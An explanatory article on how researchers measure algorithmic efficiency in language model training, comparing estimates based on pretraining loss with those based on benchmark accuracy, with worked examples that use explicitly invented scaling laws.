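# Loss versus Downstream Task Metrics in Measuring Algorithmic Efficiency

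## Training compute, loss and task scores

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a training recipe yields per unit of computation. The recipe is everything about training except the amount of computation: the model's architecture, the optimizer, the data and the sequence of training stages. As recipes improve, matching last year's model takes less computation. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold. The rate is important to AI forecasters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI research could come to accelerate itself, and names efficiency progress as the input on which existing estimates disagree most.

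To measure a saving in compute, a researcher has to hold the result constant. OpenAI made this point in 2020, when it defined algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability. It added that efficiency is easier to measure on classic problems such as sorting, because their difficulty is clearer. Sorting has an obvious end point, which is a list in the correct order. Language models have no equally obvious end point, and researchers use several different ones.

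### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Our World in Data's *artificial intelligence training computation* (2025) describes one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers.

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, counting a token again each time the model rereads it. This rule of thumb appears in *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. By this rule, training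 a model with 10 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens takes about 10^22 FLOP.

Many developers publish neither number. An outsider can then estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed the training run achieved. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an OpenAI model that took about 2,500 chip-days to train on chips with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed 30% utilization, this comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

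The usual figure for training compute covers only the final version of a system, as in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. It leaves out earlier experiments and the compute used to run the trained model. It can also be badly wrong, and Epoch AI gives its best-documented entries a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way and its most speculative ones, including GPT-4, a factor of 31. An efficiency gain is a ratio of two compute figures, so errors in either figure affect the estimated gain.

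### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 1/2, 2.30 for 1/10, and 4.61 for 1/100. The pretraining loss, which many papers call cross-entropy, is the average of these losses over text held out of training. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

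Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.50 corresponds to a perplexity of about 12.2, which means the model's average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among twelve equally likely tokens. A loss of 2.35 corresponds to a perplexity of 10.5. Both measures depend on how the model's tokenizer splits text, and Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* stresses that this matters when comparing models. Bits per byte avoids this problem by spreading the loss over bytes of text instead of tokens.

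No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. A sentence that begins "She was born in" may continue with any of a thousand towns. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, call this remainder the entropy of natural text, and they write the loss as the remainder plus two terms that shrink as the model and its training data grow. A formula of this kind is a scaling law. One invented law, with round numbers, will serve for all the worked examples:

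L(C) = 1.7 + 0.8 · (C / 10^22)^(−0.15)

Here C is training compute in FLOP and L is the loss, which no model can get below 1.7. The second term is the part of the loss that more compute can remove, and each tenfold increase in compute leaves about 71% of it. So the loss is 2.50 at 10^22 FLOP, 2.27 at 10^23 and 2.10 at 10^24. The law assumes "compute-optimal" training. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text, and compute-optimal training uses the mix in between that gives the lowest loss.

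The floor and the exponent are realistic but not precise. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a floor of 1.69, with exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens. With the best mix of parameters and tokens, these combine to an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15, for compute. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced problems in the Hoffmann fit to an optimizer that stopped too early and to rounding in the published constants. The 0.8 has no empirical source; it is set so that the loss at 10^22 FLOP is 2.50.

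### Tasks, base models and post-training

People use language models mainly to answer questions, write code or do mathematics, rather than to find out how predictable a text is. A downstream task tests one of these abilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests with a scoring rule, usually the percentage of correct answers. On a four-option multiple-choice exam, guessing earns about 25% and no model can score above 100%, so a benchmark can measure progress only over a middle range of ability.

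Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish "performance", a direct measure such as loss on a test set, from "capabilities", the real-world problems a model can solve. They describe performance as improving continuously, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. How far capabilities follow from performance is an empirical question.

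Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given an exam question, it may produce an answer or more exam questions. Post-training is the training that comes next. It includes instruction tuning, where the model learns from examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards outputs that succeed. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the broader term "post-training enhancements", which also covers better prompts, tools and surrounding software. Some of these enhancements involve no training.

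Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column from the main training figure, but benchmark scores usually come from the finished model. Dividing a model's score by its main training figure may therefore credit pretraining with gains from later stages.

### Sideways and vertical gains

Plot capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis. An old recipe traces one curve and a better recipe traces another, above it and to its left. The horizontal distance between the curves is the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which the old recipe's compute would have to grow to match the new recipe's result. Davidson and colleagues, who gave the quantity this name, compute it in four steps:

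1. Train a model with compute C under the old recipe, compute-optimally, and measure the result.
2. Train with the same compute C under the new recipe and measure again.
3. Find the compute C′ at which the old recipe would equal the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, meaning that it performs as well as the old recipe would with 4 times the compute. At 10^22 FLOP, it reaches the loss that the old recipe would reach at 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which under the invented law is 1.7 + 0.8 × 4^(−0.15), or 2.35. The old recipe's loss at 10^22 FLOP is 2.50. In an actual study, the researcher would see only these two losses and have to infer the gain from them.

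The third step is the hard one because the old recipe's curve is known only at the few budgets where somebody trained a model. Suppose those budgets are 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, with losses of 2.50 and 2.27. A straight line between the two points reaches a loss of 2.35 at 4.4 times the starting budget if drawn against the logarithm of compute, and at 6.8 times if drawn against compute itself. Both estimates exceed the true value of 4 because the real curve lies below the line, but the logarithmic one is closer. *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on how models encode the position of a token, interpolates in log compute for this reason. It calls the result a compute multiplier, which is another name for the same ratio.

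The four steps do not require the result to be a loss. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) applies the same idea to benchmark accuracy, measuring how much less compute one choice of training data needs than another to reach equal scores.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference recipe. The model in the example used 10^22 FLOP and has an effective compute of 4 × 10^22, measured in FLOP of the reference recipe. OpenAI compares the adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, because the same amount of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, build the same idea into a scaling law by letting effective parameters and effective data grow with the calendar year while the physical quantities stay fixed.

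The vertical distance between the two curves is a different quantity: the extra capability at equal compute. In the example it is 0.15 of loss. Pilz and colleagues call the vertical shift the performance effect and the leftward one the access effect, since cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level. Both shifts come from the same improvement, but their sizes need not move together. Under the invented law a recipe worth exactly 4 times the compute at every scale gives:

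| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old recipe | Loss, new recipe | Vertical gain | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 3.296 | 2.997 | 0.30 | 4 |
| 10^22 | 2.500 | 2.350 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 10^24 | 2.101 | 2.026 | 0.075 | 4 |
| 10^26 | 1.901 | 1.863 | 0.038 | 4 |

The vertical gain halves with each hundredfold increase in compute, although the recipe is as much of an improvement at the bottom of the table as at the top. Vertical gains also come in incompatible units. Davidson and colleagues ask how a gain of ten percentage points on a mathematics benchmark compares with ten on a knowledge test, or with a 10% reduction in perplexity, and there is no sensible answer. Converting each gain into compute puts them all in a common unit.

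Effective compute has limits as a measure. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful overall as 5 times the training compute, because extra compute tends to help on nearly all tasks and an enhancement may help only with, say, arithmetic. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter points out that the scaling curves may not be parallel, in which case a gain must be reported with the scale at which it was measured. The essay also notes that effective compute does not work for distillation, where a model trains on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a level that some larger model has already reached, but this gives no reason to think that distillation with the largest available compute budget would take a model past that level.

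### From gains to yearly rates

If a recipe is G times as efficient as one from m months earlier, efficiency improved by a factor of G^(12/m) per year. A fourfold gain works out to about 2.5 times a year if it took 18 months, and 16 times a year if it took 6 months.

Many papers report a halving time instead, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed result falls by half. A halving time of h months means 12/h halvings in a year, so the yearly factor is 2^(12/h):

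- 8 months gives 2^1.5, about 2.8 times a year.
- 3 months gives 2^4, or 16 times.
- 2 months gives 2^6, or 64 times.

A one-month change in halving time matters more when the halving time is short. Going from 8 months to 7 raises the yearly factor only from 2.8 to 3.3, while going from 3 months to 2 quadruples it. The differences compound, so after two years a halving time of 8 months has cut the compute requirement 8-fold and one of 2 months has cut it about 4,100-fold. This gap greatly affects estimates of how soon a small developer could reproduce a frontier model.

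### Three ways to hold capability constant

Some of the spread in published rates comes from factors such as uncertain compute figures and the choice of which models to compare. The measure of capability may also contribute, because every estimate depends on one and researchers use three kinds.

Algorithmic efficiency can be compared at a fixed pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text; at a fixed accuracy on a single benchmark, which is the share of its questions a model gets right; or at a fixed composite score, which is one number computed from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) construct a composite score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because most single benchmarks saturate within years or even months.

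A compute-equivalent gain is always measured by either loss or a task score, and the two can give different results. For example, the recipe that lowers loss from 2.50 to 2.35 at 10^22 FLOP might also use data with far more science textbooks than the old recipe's. If it scores 55% on a science exam and the old recipe needs 10^23 FLOP to match that score, the gain is 4 by loss and 10 by the exam, and both figures are correct.

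## Measuring efficiency by pretraining loss

Researchers can estimate the compute-equivalent gain between two training recipes by comparing their models' losses, which measure how well each model predicts the same text. The arithmetic is short, and most of the work is making the two losses comparable.

### The procedure

1. Set aside a text that none of the models train on, and score every model on it. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, held out about 150 million tokens and kept them out of every training set.
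2. Convert each loss to bits per byte: divide the loss by ln 2, which turns it into bits, then multiply by the number of tokens in the text and divide by its number of bytes. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.50 and its tokens average 4.5 bytes, while model B has a loss of 2.10 and its tokens average 3.6 bytes. Model A comes out at 0.80 bits per byte and model B at 0.84, so A is the better predictor despite its higher loss per token.
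3. Give every model the same amount of preceding text. A model that has read a whole chapter predicts the next word better than one that has read a sentence. Evaluators usually slide a fixed window along the text, and if the window moves in long strides, many tokens sit near its start with little before them, which raises the loss.
4. Check the training data for overlap with the held-out text. This includes overlap in kind: a model that has read most of Wikipedia has an advantage on unseen Wikipedia articles.
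5. Train the old recipe at several budgets and fit a scaling law. The usual form is L(C) = E + K · C^(−γ), where E is the floor, K sets the height of the curve and γ its steepness.
6. Invert the law. The old recipe reaches a loss L at a compute of C′ = (K / (L − E))^(1/γ). Dividing C′ by the compute that the new recipe used gives the compute-equivalent gain. For the loss of 2.35 in the earlier example, the invented law gives C′ = 4 × 10^22 FLOP and a gain of 4, without the error of straight-line interpolation.

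All of this assumes that a model computes in the same way during training and in use. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) describes an exception, a method that adds a feedback loop to an existing model, so that the loss depends on how many passes the model makes. Of eight fine-tuning recipes, the one with the lowest validation loss brought no improvement when the model generated text. The loss after eight passes, which is closer to how the model runs in use, did track accuracy. For such designs, researchers have to measure the loss with the model running as it will in use.

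### Why researchers use loss

Loss has little sampling noise, because every token of the held-out text contributes to it. On a benchmark with 400 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If per-token loss has a standard deviation of 3, the average over 150 million independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.0002. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real error is larger, but still small compared with most differences between training recipes.

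Loss can also show improvement in models that are too weak to pass any test. A model that raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to one in a thousand has improved a great deal, but it will still almost always fail the question. Small and medium-sized models score close to chance on GSM8K (school mathematics), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming), so *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the bits per byte of the correct answer given the question. This measure stays predictive where accuracy is nearly flat. Researchers can therefore compare training recipes in small experiments, and many of the loss-based results below come from models too weak to pass downstream tests.

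Loss has no top score at which strong models become indistinguishable, although each further reduction is smaller than the last.

### What a small loss difference is worth

Those small reductions can be equivalent to a large increase in compute. Under the invented law, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP has a loss 0.80 above the floor. A recipe that lowers the loss by 0.05 removes one sixteenth of that distance, and the old recipe would need (0.80 / 0.75)^(1/0.15), or about 1.5 times, the compute to match it. At 10^26 FLOP, the loss is only 0.20 above the floor, so the same reduction removes a quarter of the distance, and the old recipe would need 6.7 times the compute to match it.

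Researchers have to estimate the distance to the floor because they can't observe the floor directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) uses a floor of 1.9 for its web text and lists other published values from 1.68 to 2.01. Differences in text and tokenizer explain some of that variation, but an error of 0.1 is easy to make. The table shows how much compute a 0.05 drop in loss is worth when the true floor is 1.7 and the researcher assumes 1.6, 1.7 or 1.8, with the exponent fixed at 0.15.

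| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss before the drop | Assumed floor 1.6 | True floor 1.7 | Assumed floor 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10^24 | 2.10 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 10^26 | 1.90 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 95 |

The error is harmless at 10^22 FLOP, but at 10^26 FLOP it turns a gain of 6.7 into anything from 3.4 to 95. In practice, a researcher who assumes the wrong floor will also fit a different exponent. The new exponent cancels part of the error within the range of budgets fitted, but can make the error worse beyond it.

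The compute equivalent of a loss reduction also depends on the exponent γ. Cutting the loss above the floor by 10% is equivalent to using 1.4 times the compute if γ is 0.317, as in the law that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted to their models. The multiple is 2.0 with the invented law's exponent of 0.15, and 3.1 with 0.093, the value Gundlach and colleagues found for a modern architecture. These exponents come from different texts, tokenizers and model sizes, so converting one study's losses with another study's law is unreliable.

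Chudnovsky and colleagues applied the conversion to models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, spending 10% of the training tokens on repeated documents. At the worst repeat counts, the loss rose by only about 2 to 4%, but this was equivalent to wasting 19 to 33% of the training compute. They note that a 1% error in the distance to the floor shifts the converted figure by about 3%. Because they fitted three constants to only six models, they treat the exact percentages as point estimates and rely mainly on the pattern that a moderate number of repeats does the most harm.

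### The standard estimate from historical models

The best-known loss-based rate comes from Ho and colleagues, who analysed existing models instead of training new ones. They collected over 200 usable evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on three standard texts: two versions of WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank, an older collection long used to test language models. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, which means efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year. They explicitly excluded post-training.

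The central estimate has held steady, but the interval around it has widened. The 2024 preprint gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year. The abstract of the published version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or about 1.5- to 64-fold a year. Epoch AI later quoted the same 1.5- to 64-fold range but labelled it a 95% interval, and said it was wider because the calculation used updated data. Because this range contains all the published estimates, which run from 3- to 60-fold, a higher rate from a benchmark does not by itself contradict the loss-based one.

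Some of the uncertainty comes from the yardstick. The models in the dataset differ in tokenizer, text preparation, stride and context length, and Ho and colleagues went through the likely effects:

- Switching from whole words to pieces of words cut perplexity by about 30% in one older model. When they added a correction for vocabulary size, though, the halving time barely moved, from 8.4 to 8.0 months.
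- Longer strides raise perplexity by around 10% at realistic settings.
- Growing context lengths may have reduced loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. They count the ability to handle long contexts as largely a product of better algorithms, so removing this effect could also remove real progress.
- In one 1.3-billion-parameter model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a training set of fixed size cut WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59.

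The last of these is large. The fall in perplexity corresponds to a 0.39 fall in loss. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, or 0.11 in loss, so the change of data looks like nearly four years of progress on this text. Better data ought to count as progress, but a gain from training on more Wikipedia text may not carry over to other texts. Ho and colleagues expect this problem to affect only a few models, mostly from around the time of GPT-2 (2019). They also argue that changes in evaluation habits could not plausibly produce a 10% improvement every year. These are reasonable defences of the overall trend, but they are weaker for a comparison between two particular models, where a single difference in data or tokenizer can affect loss more than the training recipe does.

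The floor mattered less here than the table above might suggest. Their main fit has no floor because they could not estimate one reliably from the data, and a version with a floor gave a halving time of 8.8 months instead of 8.4. Most of their models with known compute used less than 10^22 FLOP, where the loss is still well above the floor. Today's largest models are closer to the floor, so it could matter more in a study of them.

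As a simpler cross-check, Ho and colleagues took a well-known model, found later models with about the same loss, and measured how quickly the compute requirement fell.

| Reference model | Range of losses | Halving time (months) | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87–3.06 | 14.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 | 2.79–2.93 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Gopher | 1.87–2.32 | 6.9 | 3.3 |

The ranges for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, yet one gives progress of 1.7-fold a year and the other 4.1-fold. Two nearly identical levels of capability should not have such different rates of progress. The rates probably differ because few later models with known compute fall in each range, so a handful of models determine the slope. The researchers therefore do not rely on this method.

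### Experiments with old and new architectures

Historical models differ in many ways at once, but an experimenter can change one component, hold the data fixed and measure the loss. Josephson (2025) reports a small experiment of this kind in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. His team measured the loss of a version of GPT-2, scaled down to about 165 million parameters, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Three improvements together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. They were layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range; rotary embeddings, which encode word positions; and FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the model's main calculations.

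Gundlach and colleagues class FlashAttention as an innovation that saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. It therefore counts toward a compute-equivalent gain if researchers measure compute in chip-time but not if they measure it in operations.

A gain of 3.5 from several years of well-known improvements is modest. Josephson argues that the largest advances do not appear at this scale. He cites gains of 10 to 50 for the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, when developers train it with large amounts of compute. His own experiment could not test this because it used a single small model, so he relied on earlier papers to judge what happens at larger scales.

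Gundlach and colleagues did test it, though also with small models. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the architecture it replaced, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained both on the same web text with the same tokenizer, at sizes from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a scaling law to each. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss above the floor to 81% of its previous value for the Transformer and 86% for the LSTM.

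This slight difference makes the curves diverge as compute grows. The LSTM needs 7.9 times the compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP (a loss of 5.3), and 29 times to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP (a loss of 4.4). Epoch AI quotes 6.3 and 26 for these two points, from an earlier version of the paper. At 2017 compute levels, the gain would be about 77 times.

Most other innovations helped by about the same factor at every scale Gundlach and colleagues tried. They built a "Retro Transformer" with four components from around 2017 in place of modern ones, and its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. The gains also overlap. Multiplying the individual improvements, including the move from the LSTM, predicts a total improvement of 21.7 times, but the full combination achieved only 7.9. An efficiency trend estimated by combining multipliers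 from separate papers is therefore likely to be too high.

The benefit of a second innovation, a better balance between parameters and training text, does depend on scale. Before 2022, developers following a scaling law from OpenAI gave their models too many parameters and too little text. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting the balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for one the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

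### How far the curves extend

Frontier developers train models with far more than 10^16 FLOP, so the gain at larger scales matters more in practice. Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. This includes the gain from better balancing parameters and text, and a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. The total is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The earlier version of the paper extended the curves to 10^23 FLOP and estimated a gain of over 20,000-fold.

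At small scale, the same innovations improve efficiency much less. Even with generous allowances for better data and tokenizers, Gundlach and colleagues find a total gain of about 76-fold at 10^15 FLOP, or about 1.5-fold a year over the same eleven years. A university group with a small budget and a company with a large one could therefore both measure progress by loss correctly and find different rates.

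The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. Epoch AI objects that it extends results from small experiments across five orders of magnitude, and that the way gains grow with scale may change with scale. Even the figure of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP requires some extrapolation, because the LSTM would need nearly 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match that Transformer, and by Epoch AI's account the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the exponents. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still agree with the experiments at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860.

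The floor, by contrast, has little effect on their result. Their models have losses above 4, so an error of 0.1 in the floor changes the distance to it by only a few percent. Small experiments are therefore much less sensitive to the floor than experiments at the frontier would be, but their results have to be extrapolated much further.

Gundlach and colleagues provide good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute within the range they measured, but their extrapolated total gain at frontier scale is little better than an order-of-magnitude estimate. It still falls short of the roughly 22,000-fold gain that the trend of Ho and colleagues implies for 2014 to 2023. That figure is also an extrapolation, because no pair of models in the historical dataset directly shows a gain that large.

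### Why the reference model changes the rate

When loss curves move apart, the measured yearly rate of progress depends on which recipe is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with the same recipe and a growing budget. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. The developer's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. The gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

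Both results are correct. The 63% comes entirely from using an existing advance with larger budgets. A forecaster who interpreted it as a rate of discovery would expect progress to continue if budgets stopped growing, but in this example it would stop immediately.

A loss-based rate is therefore meaningful only if the researcher names the reference recipe and the compute budget, even when the held-out text stays the same. A recent reference is better for forecasting because it shows what developers are still gaining over their existing methods, while an old one is better for studying the history of the field. In its own summary of the Ho study, Epoch AI warns that the gains depend on scale and that readers should not apply the average rate to models with small compute budgets.

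### Estimates from 2026

The newest loss-based evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, which METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes as a race to train a small language model to a set validation loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target loss is 3.28, and the contest began from a reproduction of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the starting code took the equivalent of 45 minutes in early 2024, that contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025, and that a later burst of improvements cut it to 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

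The contest is unusually well suited to measuring efficiency by loss. The text, target loss, hardware and approximate model size are fixed, and every record comes with its code and training curve. The contest measures time rather than operations, but this makes little difference. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the Gundlach paper, estimates the operations for each record and finds that time savings from sources other than fewer operations contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest. The operation counts are approximate because the author used AI models to extract them from the contest's logs.

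The essay puts the total gain at about 30-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. The contestants made their gains in about two years, but the essay spreads them over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, because the starting recipe resembles the original GPT-2 and many of the improvements were known before the contest. Over two years, the same gain would be about 5.5-fold a year. The seven-year rate is a more defensible measure of progress in the field, while the two-year rate measures how quickly people can optimise a fixed target once they compete over it.

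For models that use around 10^18 FLOP, the author derives almost the same rate from the Gundlach paper's experiments, 1.58-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. The author calls the match suspiciously close, and it disappears when both estimates cover the same period. For 2019 to 2023, the experiments imply a 2.85-fold total gain, while the speedrun trend implies a 6.77-fold gain. The author suggests that some speedrun tricks work only for this contest or this model size, and that the experiments probably missed some real innovations.

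The 1.6-fold annual rate excludes improvements in data, because the contest fixes the training data. The author estimates that better data, and better use of it, would add a further factor of about 10 and raise the rate to around 2.2-fold a year. This factor is based on how much text models needed to reach the same accuracy on HellaSwag, rather than the same loss. HellaSwag is a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage, and the author notes that the newer data may simply resemble it more closely.

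## Converting loss into task accuracy

The speedrun essay measures its data factor by accuracy on HellaSwag and multiplies it by a rate measured by loss. This is valid only if the compute-equivalent gain is the same whether it is measured by accuracy or by loss. A loss-to-accuracy curve gives task accuracy at each level of pretraining loss. The two gains must be equal if the old and new recipes share one curve, whatever its shape, but they can differ widely if each recipe has its own.

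### The two-step method

Researchers first fitted these curves to make forecasts. A developer who is about to spend 10^24 FLOP wants to know how the model will score on an exam, and has only small models to go by. The forecast takes two steps:

1. Train small models at several budgets and fit a power law from compute to loss.
2. Score the same models on the exam and fit an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy.

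The developer then reads off the loss at the planned budget and converts it into a score. The usual S-shaped curve is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. On a four-option exam the curve needs a floor at 25%, the score from guessing. An invented curve for such an exam, to go with the invented scaling law, is:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 · σ(8 · (2.3 − L))

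A model with a loss of 2.3 scores 62.5%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The 8 sets how steeply accuracy rises around that point. The old recipe has a loss of 2.10 at 10^24 FLOP, so its predicted accuracy is about 87%.

Several groups published versions of this method in 2024. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, related validation loss to the error rate averaged over many tasks. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models instead used the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, and converted it into accuracy with a sigmoid. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also used the loss on correct answers in its "model ladders", sets of small models used to forecast the performance of a large one. The ladders work only for multiple-choice tasks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting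 the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, point out that it is not obvious which loss to use for tasks such as writing code that passes a test.

Efficiency estimates depend on which loss is used. The loss on a benchmark's correct answers already reflects how well the training data suits that benchmark, so a good fit between this loss and accuracy is weak evidence that loss on general text predicts accuracy equally well.

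Some work assumes that the same curve relates loss to accuracy for all models. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) fitted a sigmoid relating models' losses to their scores on MMLU, a four-option exam with questions from high-school to professional level. They calculated the losses from model size and amount of training data, using a law of the kind Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, rather than measuring them. Any two models with the same size and token count therefore get the same loss, even if one had much better data. The fitted curve levels off at 80% because no model in the dataset scored higher, so a score of 85% has no corresponding loss.

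### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

The main finding on forecasting since then is that the loss step may be unnecessary. Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted this law to each of twelve benchmarks:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They fitted the law to models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute.

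The direct law's forecasts were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. Two-step forecasts from the same data were off by 4.7 points with a sigmoid and 4.4 with a straight line. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding errors. Near the midpoint of the invented curve, for example, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss becomes an error of 3 points in accuracy. The direct law's average error rose to 2.0 points over all twelve benchmarks, and its error on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K was 5.6 points.

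A researcher can invert the direct law to find the compute at which the old recipe reaches a given score, C′ = (A / −ln Q)^(1/α), without measuring loss. But the constants A and α are fitted to one recipe. When Krajewski and colleagues replaced their mixture of web text, code and mathematics with C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, scores on the code and mathematics benchmarks fell to chance. They also left out of the fit any runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because these were too noisy. An extrapolation of 6.7 times in compute is also short compared with the gaps between budgets in many efficiency studies. The experiments support using a direct fit to forecast scores within one recipe, but comparing a new recipe with an old one requires a separate curve for the old one.

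### Why a bent curve does not change the gain

Comparing two recipes by accuracy should give the same answer as comparing them by loss if they share a loss-to-accuracy curve, g. Let L_old(C) and L_new(C) be the losses that the old and new recipes reach with compute C. Assume that the old recipe's loss keeps falling as compute grows, and that accuracy keeps rising as loss falls.

- Measured by loss, the matching compute C′ satisfies L_old(C′) = L_new(C).
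- Measured by accuracy, the matching compute C″ satisfies g(L_old(C″)) = g(L_new(C)).

Since g maps different losses to different accuracies, the second equation holds only if L_old(C″) = L_new(C). This is the first equation with C″ in place of C′, and it has only one solution, so C″ = C′. Both comparisons therefore give the same compute-equivalent gain.

The proof requires only that g never flattens or reverses direction, but the number of points gained depends heavily on g's shape. The table applies the invented exam curve to the recipe equivalent to 4 times the compute.

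| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old recipe | Loss, new recipe | Accuracy, old | Accuracy, new | Points gained | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.500 | 2.350 | 37.6% | 55.1% | 17.5 | 4 |
| 10^24 | 2.101 | 2.026 | 87.3% | 92.5% | 5.2 | 4 |

The compute-equivalent gain of 4 in the first row can be recovered from accuracy alone. The new recipe's accuracy of 55.1% is 0.402 of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The sigmoid equals 0.402 at −0.40, so the loss is 2.3 + 0.40/8, or 2.35. The old recipe reaches that loss at 4 × 10^22 FLOP. In the second row, the same steps convert 92.5% to a loss of 2.026, which the old recipe reaches at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The gain in accuracy points is a vertical gain, so it can shrink with scale while the compute-equivalent gain stays at 4.

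Researchers can also use this argument to check for shared curves without measuring loss. If two recipes share a curve on every benchmark, every benchmark must give the same gain. If a coding test gives a gain of 3 and a science exam gives 10, then, barring measurement error, the recipes do not share a curve on at least one of the two. This check is useful for commercial models, whose developers rarely publish comparable losses.

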